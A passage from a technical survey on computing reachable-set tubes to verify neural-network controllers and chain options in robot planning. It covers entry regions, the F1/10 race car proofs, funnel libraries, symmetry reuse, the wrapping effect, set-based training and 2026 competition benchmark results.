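The stopping line bounds the car's position error along the direction of travel, as an error-correcting controller would. If we measure each stretch from its own beginning, the End of the example becomes $[0, 0.6)$. A car that starts the next stretch anywhere in this range ends it in $[3, 3.6)$ again, so $[0, 0.6)$ is an entry region for any number of stretches. SceneChecker can find such regions automatically because it stores the start sets it has already analysed and subtracts them from each new one. Here it would analyse $[0, 0.2]$ for the first stretch and the new part, from 0.2 to 0.6, for the second. The third stretch adds nothing new, so two tube computations cover a corridor of any length.

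Ivanov and colleagues search for entry regions by simulation. They give each type of track segment an entry box and an exit box, and the first entry boxes contain just the permitted start states. The algorithm then simulates runs from random states in the boxes. If a run from an entry box ends outside the exit box, the algorithm enlarges the exit box to include the final state. It enlarges an entry box in the same way if a car can arrive outside it from the previous segment. The search fails if a box would have to include a start state from which a simulated car crashed. Otherwise, it returns the smallest boxes consistent with all the simulations. These boxes are only candidates because the simulations may have missed the worst runs, so a tube computation still has to prove that they work.

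### The race car in detail

Ivanov and colleagues simulated a race car called the F1/10. Its state is two position coordinates, a heading and a speed. The throttle is constant, which gives a top speed of 2.4 metres per second, and a neural network sets the steering angle ten times a second. The track is 1.5 metres wide, with ordinary turns of 90 degrees and sharp turns of 120 degrees, and the car must not touch the walls.

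They first tried training one network to drive a complete track, but no network finished a lap safely, even with 256 neurons per layer. Separate controllers for the segments learned quickly and reliably. Although the method allows one controller for each of the five segment types, they trained only two, one for each kind of right turn. For left turns they mirrored the sensor readings and reversed the steering command, and on straights they reused the controller for 90-degree turns.

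They also verified two versions of the car. In the simpler version, the controller receives the exact state and the correct segment type, and each network has two layers of 16 neurons. In the harder version, the controller receives only a laser scan with 21 rays that reach up to 5 metres. The real scanner has 1,081 rays, but verification work grows exponentially with the number of rays. The main text gives the laser controllers 64 neurons per layer, whereas the appendix gives 32.

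The car also has to predict the segment type from the scan, although a sharp turn looks like a straight while the corner is out of range. It uses six networks for this. One predicts the segment type, and then a detector for that type checks for the end of the segment. When the detector finds that the car has left the segment, the first network predicts the type again. If the first prediction was wrong, the detector should find the mismatch at the next reading and trigger a new prediction. The current prediction carries over between readings, so the tube computation has to track it along with the car's position.

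For each segment type, Ivanov and colleagues prove that the car travels safely from the entry region to the exit region and that it does not trigger a change of segment before reaching the exit region. Both proofs allow for wrong predictions.

The entry region is the same for every segment type, because any segment may follow any other. For the laser version, the search produced a region 8 centimetres wide and 24 centimetres long, with headings that differ by about a third of a degree and a speed of exactly 2.4 metres per second. The proof therefore does not cover a standing start. Ivanov and colleagues enlarged the region slightly to leave room for excess in the tubes, divided it into pieces 5 millimetres on a side and computed a tube for each piece. The averages per piece were:

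| Segment | Pieces | Branches | Hours in total | Hours for the networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 1,000 | 8.22 | 5.80 | 0.31 |
| 90° left | 1,000 | 6.77 | 7.08 | 0.35 |
| 120° right | 1,000 | 12.17 | 12.22 | 0.58 |
| 120° left | 1,000 | 14.62 | 11.41 | 0.53 |
| Straight, first part | 20 | 1.35 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The algorithm branches when a laser ray could hit either of two walls, depending on where the car is in the current set. It has to follow each branch separately, and some pieces led to more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. The four turns took about 36,500 hours of computation in total. Ivanov and colleagues ran the pieces in parallel on an 80-core machine, which would take about 19 days if each piece used one core and no core was idle. The version with exact state information took about four hours of computation,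 starting from an entry region 30 centimetres wide.

Much of this work comes from how the option stops. In theory, the car changes segments at the exact moment it crosses the boundary, but a controller that runs every tenth of a second may not detect the crossing until the car is up to 0.24 metres past it. The entry region has to include this overshoot. Without the overshoot, 20 pieces per turn were enough and each took two to three hours, about 208 hours in total. Verifying the turns with it took roughly 175 times as much computing time.

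Straights can be of any length above a minimum, so no fixed time horizon covers them all. Ivanov and colleagues therefore look for a set of states to which the car keeps returning. They do not require the car to stay in the set at every step, because a car that points slightly outwards at the edge of the set leaves it at once, even though the controller soon brings it back. They prove that the car reaches the set from the entry region, and that from anywhere in the set it returns after some number of steps, farther along the track and without having strayed too far. The laser readings on a straight do not depend on how far along it the car is, so one proof covers the remaining length.

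Ivanov and colleagues changed the reward function and retrained the controllers three or four times before verification succeeded. Part of the reward is for returning the car to the middle of the track after a turn, because otherwise the exit region would not fit into the next entry region.

Ivanov and colleagues used the original Verisig. Verisig 2.0 handles the networks faster, but that would save little time here because the networks account for only about 5% of the total. Tighter bounds, however, could reduce the number of branches. Other later work lets each hand-over succeed with a stated probability instead of requiring certainty.

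### Libraries of funnels and maneuvers

The race car needs only one proof per segment type, however often that type occurs on a track. A robot in an unknown environment can similarly save work by computing tubes for its maneuvers in advance and combining them once it detects the obstacles. Majumdar and Tedrake (2017), in *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, do this for a small airplane that flies between obstacles at about 12 miles per hour. Before flight, they compute a finite library of trajectories, each with a feedback controller and a funnel that contains the airplane's state despite bounded disturbances. During flight, the planner chains funnels that avoid the obstacles.

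Their funnels do not come from following a set of states through time. The algorithm looks for a function $V(x,t)$ that measures how far the state is from the planned trajectory, and for a bound $\rho(t)$ such that no state with $V \le \rho$ can cross the boundary. For example, suppose the sideways error of an airplane satisfies $\dot x = -x + w$, where $w$ is a gust between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. With $V = x^2$, the rate of change is

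$$\dot V = -2x^2 + 2xw,$$

which is never positive when $x$ is at $0.1$ or $-0.1$. An airplane that starts within 0.1 of its path therefore stays there.

For larger systems, the condition requires that a certain polynomial never be negative. This is hard to decide in general, so the algorithm tries to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, which would prove that it is never negative. Efficient optimization methods exist for this search. Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the search can fail even when the funnel is valid.

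The width of a funnel can change which maneuver is best. Majumdar and Tedrake describe an aircraft that can either roll sharply or fly straight. Without gusts, both maneuvers would miss the trees, the roll by a large distance and the straight flight by a small one. But gusts disturb the roll much more, so its funnel may hit a tree while the narrow funnel of the straight flight does not. If every funnel hits something, the aircraft can switch to hovering.

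Earlier methods reused less. Tedrake's LQR-trees cover a region with funnels that all lead to one goal, but the tree does not allow for obstacles that appear later. A *barrier certificate* is a function whose level set separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones. It depends on the obstacles from the start, so a new obstacle requires a new search.

A *maneuver automaton*, introduced by Frazzoli and colleagues, is a graph that records which maneuvers can follow one another. A planner can search it like any other finite model. To make the resulting plan provably safe, one can compute a tube for each maneuver and include a transition only if the first maneuver's End fits inside the second one's start set. While the robot is moving, the planner then has to check only the obstacles, because the transitions were checked in advance.

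### A smaller tube for the measured state

A tube stored in a library has to cover every permitted start state. When the maneuver begins, the robot can measure its actual state. The tube from that state alone is much smaller, but computing it from scratch may take too long. *Utilizing Dependencies to Obtain Subsets of Reachable Sets* (Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff, 2020) shows how to extract the smaller tube from the stored one.

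Their method requires a representation that describes the reachable states as a function of the start state, as polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models do. One of their examples is a nonlinear system whose start states fill the square $x_1 = -1 + 0.2\alpha_1$, $x_2 = 1 + 0.2\alpha_2$, with both factors between $-1$ and 1. After one second, the first coordinate is

$$x_1 = 0.73 + 0.25\,\alpha_1 + 0.26\,\alpha_2 - 0.04\,\alpha_1^2 + 0.05\,\beta_1,$$

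where $\beta_1$, also between $-1$ and 1, represents the error of the computation. Over all start states, $x_1$ lies between 0.13 and 1.25. If a measurement gives the start state $(-0.9, 1.08)$, then $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.4$. Inserting these values leaves only the error term free and gives a range from about 0.90 to 1.00.

The result is sound because the error terms cover every start state in the original set, including the measured one. But the method cannot reduce these terms. The second coordinate has an error of up to 0.27 in either direction, so its range shrinks only from 1.14 to 0.54. If the measurement is uncertain, the planner can insert a range of values for each factor. Intervals and support functions do not allow this extraction because they do not record which start state leads to which end state.

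For a system with $n$ state variables, the number of operations grows as $n^2$ for extraction and $n^5$ for the full computation. Kochdumper and colleagues applied extraction to a left turn by an autonomous car and obtained the smaller tube in 0.06 seconds instead of 21.4.

This can also allow a hand-over that would otherwise be ruled out. In the example with the stopping line, half-second checks give an End of $[3, 3.6)$, which does not fit into $[3, 3.5]$. If the car measures a position of 0.1 and a speed of 1.1, it will be at 2.85 after 2.5 seconds and stop at 3.4 half a second later, so the next option can take over. The same formulas help when designing the library. Kochdumper and colleagues used them to find the largest box of start states for which the final set satisfies a given constraint, in a fraction of a second instead of several minutes.

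### Moving and rotating tubes

Turning left at one junction is much like turning left at another, so a planner can often reuse a tube by moving it to a new place. In the running example, the two legs of the detour are each 3 units long, and the second is the first rotated by 90 degrees. The obstacle is on the robot's left at the same distance in both legs, so one tube and one obstacle check cover both.

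SceneChecker applies this idea to whole plans. Write $\xi(x_0, s, t)$ for the state at time $t$ of a vehicle that starts at $x_0$ and follows segment $s$. A *symmetry* consists of a map $\gamma$ for states and a map $\rho$ for segments such that

$$\gamma\bigl(\xi(x_0, s, t)\bigr) = \xi\bigl(\gamma(x_0), \rho(s), t\bigr).$$

Transforming a finished trajectory must give the same result as transforming the start state and the segment first and then letting the vehicle drive.

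The tool moves and rotates every segment so that it lies on the horizontal axis and ends at the origin. Segments of equal length then coincide, and the tool treats them as a single group. It moves the obstacles near each segment in the same way and checks one tube against all of them. This can cause false alarms, because an obstacle near one segment now counts for the whole group. The start set also grows, because it must cover every way a vehicle can enter any segment in the group. If the check fails, the tool splits a group in half and starts again. It stops when it has proved the plan safe, or reports "unknown" when further splitting cannot help.

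Sibai and colleagues compared SceneChecker with the two tools that it can call to compute tubes. One is Flow\*, and the other is DryVR, which estimates tubes from randomly sampled runs. The controllers in these tests were conventional ones, and the times are in minutes:

| Vehicle | Segments | Tubes computed by SceneChecker | Flow\* alone | SceneChecker with Flow\* | DryVR alone | SceneChecker with DryVR |
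|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6 | 4 | 2.11 | 0.52 | 1.28 | 0.15 |
| Car | 140 | 1 | 17.52 | 0.79 | 10.57 | 0.65 |
| Car | 458 | 1 | 73.06 | 4.34 | 71.41 | 4.24 |
| Car | 520 | 7 | 61.53 | 4.96 | 94.62 | 4.37 |
| Car, more obstacles | 520 | 39 | 60.67 | 31.73 | 96.02 | 8.69 |
| Drone | 140 | 1 | over 120 | 12.62 | 4.97 | 0.88 |
| Drone | 520 | 1 | over 120 | 34.89 | 56.19 | 3.17 |
| Drone, varying height | 188 | 36 | over 120 | over 120 | 8.03 | 3.04 |

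The average speedup was 14-fold. It exceeded 20-fold for the car with 520 segments and DryVR, but was less than twofold with Flow\* when the same plan had more obstacles. The plans also suited the method. In those with 140, 458 and 520 segments, all the segments initially fell into one group, so they must have had the same length. In many cases, computing tubes no longer took up most of the running time. For the car with 458 segments, computing the single tube with DryVR took 0.04 minutes, and almost all of the remaining four minutes went into other work, such as transforming sets.

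For drones with neural-network controllers, Sibai and colleagues used only DryVR to compute tubes. With DryVR, SceneChecker took 5.34 minutes on the plan with 520 segments, compared with 61.31 for DryVR alone. DryVR works from samples, so these results are not proofs in the sense of the soundness theorem. Sibai, Li and Mitra (2020) explain in the extended preprint of *SceneChecker* that Verisig needed up to 30 minutes for four segments and that NNV's tubes were too wide to use. Symmetry makes Verisig more practical because SceneChecker needed only 13 tubes for this plan. At 7.5 minutes per segment, 13 tubes would take less than two hours, compared with 65 hours for 520. But wider tubes could force SceneChecker to split more groups.

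### When symmetry fails

Gravity breaks the symmetry between flying level and climbing, which is why the drone with varying height needed 36 tubes. A slope or a steady wind also breaks symmetry for a ground vehicle. SceneChecker does not check the symmetry maps users supply, so a wrong map can lead to a wrong proof.

The controller has to be symmetric too, and training does not guarantee this. The drone's network received its position relative to the planned path, so moving the whole scene did not change its commands. But when Sibai and colleagues rotated the scene, the commands did not rotate with it. They added a wrapper that rotates the state into a standard direction, runs the network and rotates the command back. This changes the controller, so the drone has to fly with the wrapper in place. Ivanov and colleagues had the same problem with their laser-guided car. Left and right turns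 are mirror images and share their controllers, but the predictor treats them differently, so each turn needed its own proof.

Disturbances can also break a symmetry. In the running example, wheel slip adds an error of up to 0.05 units per second to each component of the velocity, so the possible errors form a square. If the robot drives diagonally, the error at right angles to its path can reach 0.071 units per second, the distance from the centre of the square to a corner. A tube computed for driving left and then rotated by 45 degrees allows for only 0.05. After six seconds the robot can be 0.42 units to one side of its path, but the rotated tube allows for only 0.3. To make the tube safe to rotate, the algorithm can compute it for all errors in a disc of radius 0.071, which contains the square and is unchanged by rotation.

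## Why tubes become too wide and what narrows them

A tube can be too wide because the algorithm adds states that no run visits. Even an exact tube is too wide if its start set contains states that the robot never occupies at that point in the plan. More accurate computation removes the added states, but only a smaller start set or a different policy can narrow an exact tube.

### The wrapping effect

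Suppose the point robot drives around an eight-sided loop, with one option per side. The planner describes each option's start set as a box aligned with the direction of travel. This direction turns by 45 degrees at every corner, so the old box lies diagonally in the new coordinates. If the old box is a square, the smallest new box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. After eight corners the sides are $(\sqrt{2})^8 = 16$ times as long, so the start square in the running example grows from 0.2 units wide to 3.2. The real uncertainty is still 0.2 units, because the robot only moved. The growth caused by repeatedly enclosing a rotated set in a new box is called the *wrapping effect*.

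The box around a rotating set grows more when the rotation is split into smaller turns. If a square turns by an angle $\theta$, the axis-aligned box around it has sides $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$ times as long. Over a full circle, 72 turns of 5 degrees multiply the sides by 319, and the factor approaches $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$ as the turns shrink. Shorter time steps usually tighten a tube, but they can widen it if the algorithm draws a new box after every step.

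Zonotopes avoid the problem because they rotate with the system, but their lists of generators grow quickly. In the method from *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024), each nonlinear layer of a network can add one generator per neuron. The benchmark robot's network has 128 hidden neurons and two outputs, so it could add 130 generators to a four-dimensional set in each control period, or 3,900 over a six-second option.

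Wrapping returns if a tool shortens the list of generators by substituting a box. *RAZeR* (2026), a paper on this reduction step, recommends measuring how much it widens the tube over the whole computation, since a box that fits well now may fit badly after later rotations. Bjørn and colleagues sometimes avoid adding generators by representing the sum of two sets with a support function.

### Errors that feed on the width of the set

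The network's bounds add states too, even when the algorithm keeps each control paired with its state. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input ranges from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$. Two parallel lines that enclose its output are at least

$$\frac{-l\,u}{u-l}$$

apart. For inputs in $[-w,w]$ this gap is $w/2$, so a set twice as wide produces twice the error. The error widens the next set of states, which then produces larger errors in the next control period. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, point out that such errors also accumulate from layer to layer, which limits how well these methods scale to large networks.

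The size of the set matters even more when the dynamics are nonlinear. *Computing finite abstractions with robustness margins via local reachable set over-approximation* encloses such dynamics by replacing the equations with a linear approximation at the centre of a cell and bounding the remainder. The remainder is quadratic in the cell's width, so it roughly quadruples when the width doubles.

### Width that comes from using options

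Options widen tubes further because they start from abstract states and often stop on events. If a robot moves at speed $v$ and its stopping time is uncertain by $\Delta$, End becomes up to $v\Delta$ longer. For the race car, this overshoot was the main reason each turn needed 1,000 tubes instead of 20.

Resetting to whole abstract states adds width at every hand-over. In the corridor from the discussion of entry regions, the controller halves the sideways error in each stretch and drift adds up to 0.05 units. If the abstract states are strips 0.2 wide, a robot that starts in the middle strip, $[-0.1, 0.1]$, can end anywhere in that strip but not outside it. If the tube computation adds 0.02 on each side, the computed end set becomes $[-0.12, 0.12]$ and spills into both neighbouring strips. The plan must then cover all three strips in full, so the corridor has to be at least 0.6 wide. An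 entry region that did not have to follow the strips would be only 0.28 wide.

A reset can also cause wrapping, as it did on the eight-sided loop. If the planner encloses every End in a box, the box grows at each corner even when the algorithm uses zonotopes throughout each option.

### Choosing the size of the abstract states

Large abstract states keep the high-level model small, but every tube must start from the whole state. Suppose the map in the running example has square cells 1 unit wide, with edges at $-0.5$, $0.5$, $1.5$ and so on, and wheel slip is again up to 0.05 units per second. The robot starts within 0.1 of $(3,3)$ in each coordinate, so the detour actually ends in $[-0.4, 0.4]^2$, inside the goal. But its abstract state is the whole cell $[2.5, 3.5]^2$, from which the detour can end anywhere in $[-0.8, 0.8]^2$.

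The tube still clears the obstacle by 0.2, but End now extends into the cell $[0.5, 1.5]^2$, which contains a corner of the obstacle. Every option that starts in this cell fails the check, because a tube includes its start states. The planner can only stop the robot there, outside the goal. A plan that begins with the detour therefore cannot guarantee reaching the goal, although the real robot always reaches it.

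Such a failure can spread. If a cell has no permitted option that leads to the goal, the planner can't use any option that might end in that cell. Other cells may then lose their last usable option, and so on until no plan is left.

Halving the cell width solves the problem here. With edges at $-0.25$, $0.25$, $0.75$ and so on, the detour ends in $[-0.55, 0.55]^2$. This square touches nine cells, all clear of the obstacle. From any of these cells that is not already inside the goal, a short corrective option can bring the robot into the goal.

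Halving the width of the cells along every variable multiplies their number by 4 in the plane and by 16 for the benchmark robot, which has four state variables. Dividing each of the four ranges into ten parts gives $10^4 = 10{,}000$ cells, so each option that can start in all of them needs 10,000 tubes. The race car's tubes for a 90-degree right turn took an average of 5.8 hours each, and at that rate 10,000 tubes would take 58,000 hours. If the dynamics and the policy do not depend on where the robot is on the map, one tube for each of the 100 combinations of heading and speed is enough, although the planner still has to compare the moved tubes with the obstacles around each cell. The planner can also reduce the work by splitting only the cells where a check fails.

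### Splitting the start set

Simulation helps identify which kind of excess makes a tube too wide. If simulated runs from the whole start set nearly fill the tube, computing it more accurately won't narrow it much. If they occupy only a thin part of it, the algorithm is probably adding most of the width.

In that case the algorithm can divide the start set, compute a tube from each part and take the union. The network's inputs then cover smaller ranges, which reduces the errors. A ReLU neuron whose input no longer changes sign within a part adds no error. The planner can keep the original abstract state, so the high-level model does not grow. But splitting cannot narrow an exact tube. The detour from the one-unit cell still ends in $[-0.8, 0.8]^2$ however many parts the algorithm uses.

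The number of parts grows the same way as the number of cells. For the standard controller in the navigation task, CROWN-Reach divided the start square into 40 by 16 parts, which gave 640 tubes. It did not have to divide heading or speed, because the benchmark robot starts with both at exactly zero. An option in the middle of a plan starts with a range of headings and speeds, and dividing each range into ten parts would raise the number of tubes to 64,000.

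### Keeping dependence across steps and branching

An alternative is to track how later states depend on the start state. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) distinguishes two ways of computing a chain of sets. *Concrete* reachability puts the states into a new box at each time step, which discards the relations between variables and between times. *Symbolic* reachability expresses the bounds at later steps as linear functions of the start state and all the disturbances so far. On the eight-sided loop, eight symbolic turns of 45 degrees combine into one full turn, so the square comes back at its original size.

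The symbolic method propagates bounds through one copy of the network and the dynamics for every step. It also needs a box at each step to set the ranges over which its linear bounds hold, so loose boxes still loosen the result. Akinwande and colleagues therefore use concrete reachability by default and symbolic reachability only at the steps where the check fails.

Their algorithm, CLIPPER, adds *branch-and-bound*, which splits a problem only where the current bounds are too loose:

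1. It computes bounds for the whole problem and stops if they prove the property.
2. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, which would show that the property is false.
3. If it finds none, it divides the problem in two, either by splitting the range of a state variable at some time step or by splitting the input range of a neuron, for example at zero.
4. It repeats the procedure on both halves until it has proved every part.

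CLIPPER chooses a split by estimating how much each candidate would improve the bounds. It can split the states at a later step as well as at the start. With 96 parts, allowing later splits made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller in volume on two benchmarks than splitting only the start set, but took 25% and 15% longer. After a later split, the bounds computed for one part hold only for runs that pass through that part, so CLIPPER recomputes the later boxes for each part.

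The number of parts can grow exponentially in the worst case, and CLIPPER still reports its sets as boxes. Akinwande and colleagues think the boxes are probably why CORA, which uses zonotopes, did better in the navigation task, where changes of heading rotate the set. In their discrete-time version of the task, CLIPPER took 865 seconds for the standard controller and CORA took 265. A tube for planning would also have to enclose the motion between time steps.

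### Working forwards and backwards

Errors have less time to build up if the algorithm follows the system forwards for only part of an option and works backwards from the goal and the obstacle for the rest. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that move in discrete steps. For a 50-step option, for example, the algorithm might compute 47 steps forwards and 3 backwards.

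To prove that the robot reaches the goal, FABRIC computes a set of states from which the robot is certain to be in the goal three steps later. The set may leave out some states with this property, but it must not include any without it. The proof succeeds if the forward set at step 47 lies entirely inside this set.

For safety, the backward set must contain every state from which the robot *might* enter the obstacle within three steps, though it may also contain extra states. The forward sets up to step 47 must avoid the obstacle, and the set at step 47 must also avoid the backward set.

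Backward sets take a lot of computation because many different states can lead to the same next state. To find the states that might reach the obstacle, FABRIC starts from the whole region in which the system operates, computes a smaller box that still contains them all, and repeats the calculation within that box. To find states that are certain to reach the goal, it proposes a box, for example by sampling, and checks it with a forward computation.

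Whether FABRIC is faster than forward analysis depends on the problem. For the largest of three controllers for a simple car model, forward analysis took 2,928 seconds. FABRIC took 794 seconds, with 385 spent proving that the car reaches its goal and 409 proving that it avoids the unsafe states. On an easy problem with a cart, FABRIC took 17 seconds, compared with 2 for forward analysis. For a rotating body with six state variables, FABRIC took about twice as long as forward analysis. Finding the states certain to reach the goal was particularly slow for this problem, taking about an hour and a half for five backward steps.

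The backward sets could also help with chaining options. The hand-over condition requires a start set of states from which the next option is certain to succeed, and FABRIC computes such a set without first choosing an abstract state.

### Training a policy that is easier to verify

An engineer can also narrow the tube by changing the policy instead of improving the analysis. In *set-based training*, the learning algorithm computes the network's outputs for a whole set of inputs and penalises the width of the set of those outputs. Koller and colleagues introduced the method for networks that classify data, and Wendl and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning.

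At each training step, the method of Wendl and colleagues places a box of radius $\varepsilon$ around the current state and encloses the policy's outputs for all states in it. The robot carries out only the control $c$ at the centre of this output set. In the simpler version of the method, the update then tries to increase

$$Q(s,c) - \frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\sum_i \ln w_i,$$

where $Q(s,c)$ is the estimated return from using control $c$ in state $s$, $w_i$ is the width of the output set in the $i$-th control variable, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes the policy react less to small differences between states. Because $w_i$ is the width of the computed enclosure, it also favours networks that the algorithm can enclose tightly.

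Training against individual disturbances did not have this effect. In experiments by Wendl and colleagues, policies trained on deliberately chosen sensor errors coped better with errors of the same type, but the return the tools could guarantee against all permitted errors was no higher than after ordinary training. With set-based training, the policies passed verification with errors up to nine times as large.

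The navigation task in the 2026 competition tests whether this helps tools that had no part in the training. Sasaki and colleagues provide two controllers of the same size, one with standard training and one with set-based training. The tools had to prove the same property for both:

| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
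| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s, 640 parts | 22.5 s, 25 parts |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result reported | 32.6 s, 225 parts |

CORA was about 180 times faster on the set-trained controller, and CROWN-Reach was six times faster. CORA's developers also invented the training method, which uses zonotopes like those in their tool, so CORA may benefit more than other tools. But the training also helped CROWN-Reach, which encloses the network with linear bounds instead of zonotopes, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller. In Wendl and colleagues' own navigation test, an older tool, NNV, also verified only the set-trained controller, although it took 1,903 seconds.

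These results come from one task and one pair of controllers, so they do not show how large the gain would be elsewhere. The training does not guarantee that a proof will succeed, and the planner still needs a tube for the finished policy. Retraining a policy also invalidates any tubes already computed for it.

### Whether set-based training costs performance

The competition measured verification, not how well the two robots drove. Wendl and colleagues found that set-based training worsened performance in some of their experiments. A drone that had to reach a given height climbed and descended more slowly after this training and arrived later. When sensor errors are small or absent, policies trained this way can achieve a lower return than ordinary ones. A weaker penalty reduces this loss but also reduces robustness somewhat. The more elaborate version, which also penalises the width of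 the estimated returns, recovered performance at small errors and remained more robust than ordinary training at large ones.

Other ways of making a policy robust can reduce its performance more than set-based training does. For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, the worst runs after set-based training were better than the worst runs after training against individual disturbances, even without noise. No existing tool could compute reachable sets for this robot, so the comparison is based on simulated runs.

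Training takes longer. Ten rounds on the navigation task took 4.4 seconds with the simpler version and 12.4 with the more elaborate one, compared with 2.4 for ordinary training. For the hopping robot, the simpler version took almost eight times as long as ordinary training.

For options, a gentler policy can have another disadvantage, because it corrects less of the difference between start positions. In the earlier example of the robot on a line, the policy $u = -kx$ holds each control for half a second. From a start in $[1,2]$, the robot ends in $[0.5,1]$ when $k = 1$ and in the wider interval $[0.75,1.5]$ when $k = 0.5$, even though the set of controls is half as wide for $k = 0.5$. An algorithm that treats state and control as separate intervals instead computes a wider result for the stronger policy, 1.5 compared with 1.25 for the gentler one.

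A gentler policy can thus improve the result of a loose analysis while making the exact End wider, which is bad for a hand-over. It does have an advantage when there are sensor errors, because a strong reaction amplifies them. An engineer training an option for use in a chain can add a reward for ending close to the middle of the next entry region, as Ivanov and colleagues did for the race car. This keeps the penalty on strong reactions from removing the corrections that the hand-over needs.

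## How far tube computation scales to learned policies

The competition that includes the navigation task is also the best public measure of how large a learned controller the tools can handle. In 2026, it ran four tools on 12 benchmarks on the same 64-core server. The controllers are small. According to Sasaki and colleagues, none has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, and tools that examine a network in isolation can handle larger ones. The table gives times in seconds for five of the benchmarks and omits immrax, which analyses continuous feedback and therefore different systems.

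| Benchmark | State variables | Control steps | Hidden neurons | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 100 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 500 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude of a rotating body | 6 | 30 | 192 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 192 | 33.4 | 3,466 | not verified |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | 512 | not verified | no result | not verified |

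The quadrotor is a drone with four rotors. Its three position coordinates and three velocity components can each start anywhere between $-0.4$ and $0.4$, and the controller has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does. CROWN-Reach divided the start set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with start ranges from $-0.004$ to $0.004$, a hundred times narrower in each of the six variables. Covering the original start set would take $100^6 = 10^{12}$ sets of that size.

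In the CartPole benchmark, a network balances a pole on a moving cart, making a decision every 0.02 seconds. The pole must be upright and almost still from the eighth second to the tenth, so a proof has to cover 500 decisions. Only CORA completed a proof, in 227 seconds, and only after its developers had cut the range of each of the four start variables to 40% of its original width. By volume, the proof covers $0.4^4$, or 2.6%, of the original start set.

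No tool verified the docking benchmark for its full start set, although it has only four state variables and linear dynamics. The spacecraft's speed must never exceed $0.2 + 0.002054\,d$, where $d$ is its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this nonlinear limit, but the start set also leaves very little room for error. At the corner closest to the target, both position coordinates are 70, so $d$ is about 99 and the limit is 0.403. Both velocity components can be 0.28 there, which gives a speed of 0.396. An enclosure that adds 2% to this speed fails the check. JuliaReach found a proof when it halved the range of start velocities, which lowers the top speed at that corner to 0.198. CORA's sets instead grew out of control over the 40 seconds, even though the simulated runs looked stable.

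In another benchmark, a "verified" result covers less than the benchmark requires. Nine small networks advise a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, and at each step the pilot may choose among up to three accelerations. The aircraft has to stay clear whatever the pilot chooses, and ten steps allow up to $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences of choices. JuliaReach checked only the rule of always choosing the middle acceleration. CORA and CROWN-Reach also checked the rule of choosing, at each step, the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together. The worst choice at one step may not be part of the worst sequence, so neither rule covers every sequence the pilot could choose. If an option leaves choices to a person, its tube has to include the states reachable under every allowed sequence of choices.

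The verdicts have hardly changed in a year. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) used the same 12 benchmarks, which the organisers had carried over from 2024. The main change in 2026 was speed. After a rewrite of its Taylor-model libraries, JuliaReach cut its time from 40 minutes to 14 for a double pendulum and from 16 seconds to 7 for the unicycle. A fixed set of benchmarks cannot show whether the tools can now handle much larger networks, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest adding some.

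### Which features make a proof difficult

Network size explains little of the difference between these benchmarks. The quadrotor's controller has fewer than half as many neurons as the unicycle's and makes the same number of decisions, yet CROWN-Reach took about 330 times as long on it. Akinwande and colleagues found a reason by analysing the unicycle with CLIPPER. Only seven of the 500 neurons in its network could receive inputs of either sign in the first pass, and the other ReLU neurons need no approximation. Most of the excess in the computed sets came from the robot's dynamics, so on the competition's benchmarks CLIPPER always split the range of a state variable rather than a neuron. A larger network could account for more of the excess.

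The size of the start set matters more than the number of state variables or decisions. JuliaReach took 7 seconds for the rotating body, whose six state variables each start in a range 0.01 wide. It took 10 seconds for the quadrotor with start ranges 0.008 wide, although the quadrotor has twice as many state variables and its controller makes 50 decisions instead of 30. Both controllers have three hidden layers of 64 neurons. With start ranges 0.8 wide, JuliaReach could not verify the quadrotor. The comparison is only suggestive because the two systems differ in other ways, but it points to a likely problem for abstract models, in which every tube starts from a whole cell.

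Tubes also become looser over long runs. Shen and Chou measured this for a quadrotor with a neural controller by comparing the volume of the computed sets with an estimate from dense sampling. Over their standard time span, the computed volume was typically 1.9 times the estimate. Over a span five times as long, the ratio was 18.6, which understates the looseness because it excludes the 42% of cases in which the computed volume became infinite. Dividing the start set into eight parts reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite cases to 24%.

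A high control frequency has a similar effect, because the policy makes more decisions in the same time. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this is why most tools failed on CartPole. Options can help because a ten-second task divided into five options needs tubes of only two seconds each, as long as the End of each option fits inside a fixed entry region for the next.

### What graphics processors have made easier

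A graphics processing unit (GPU) carries out many identical calculations at once. This suits CROWN, which computes its linear bounds mostly by matrix multiplication. It also suits splitting the start set, because the bounds for each part can be computed independently.

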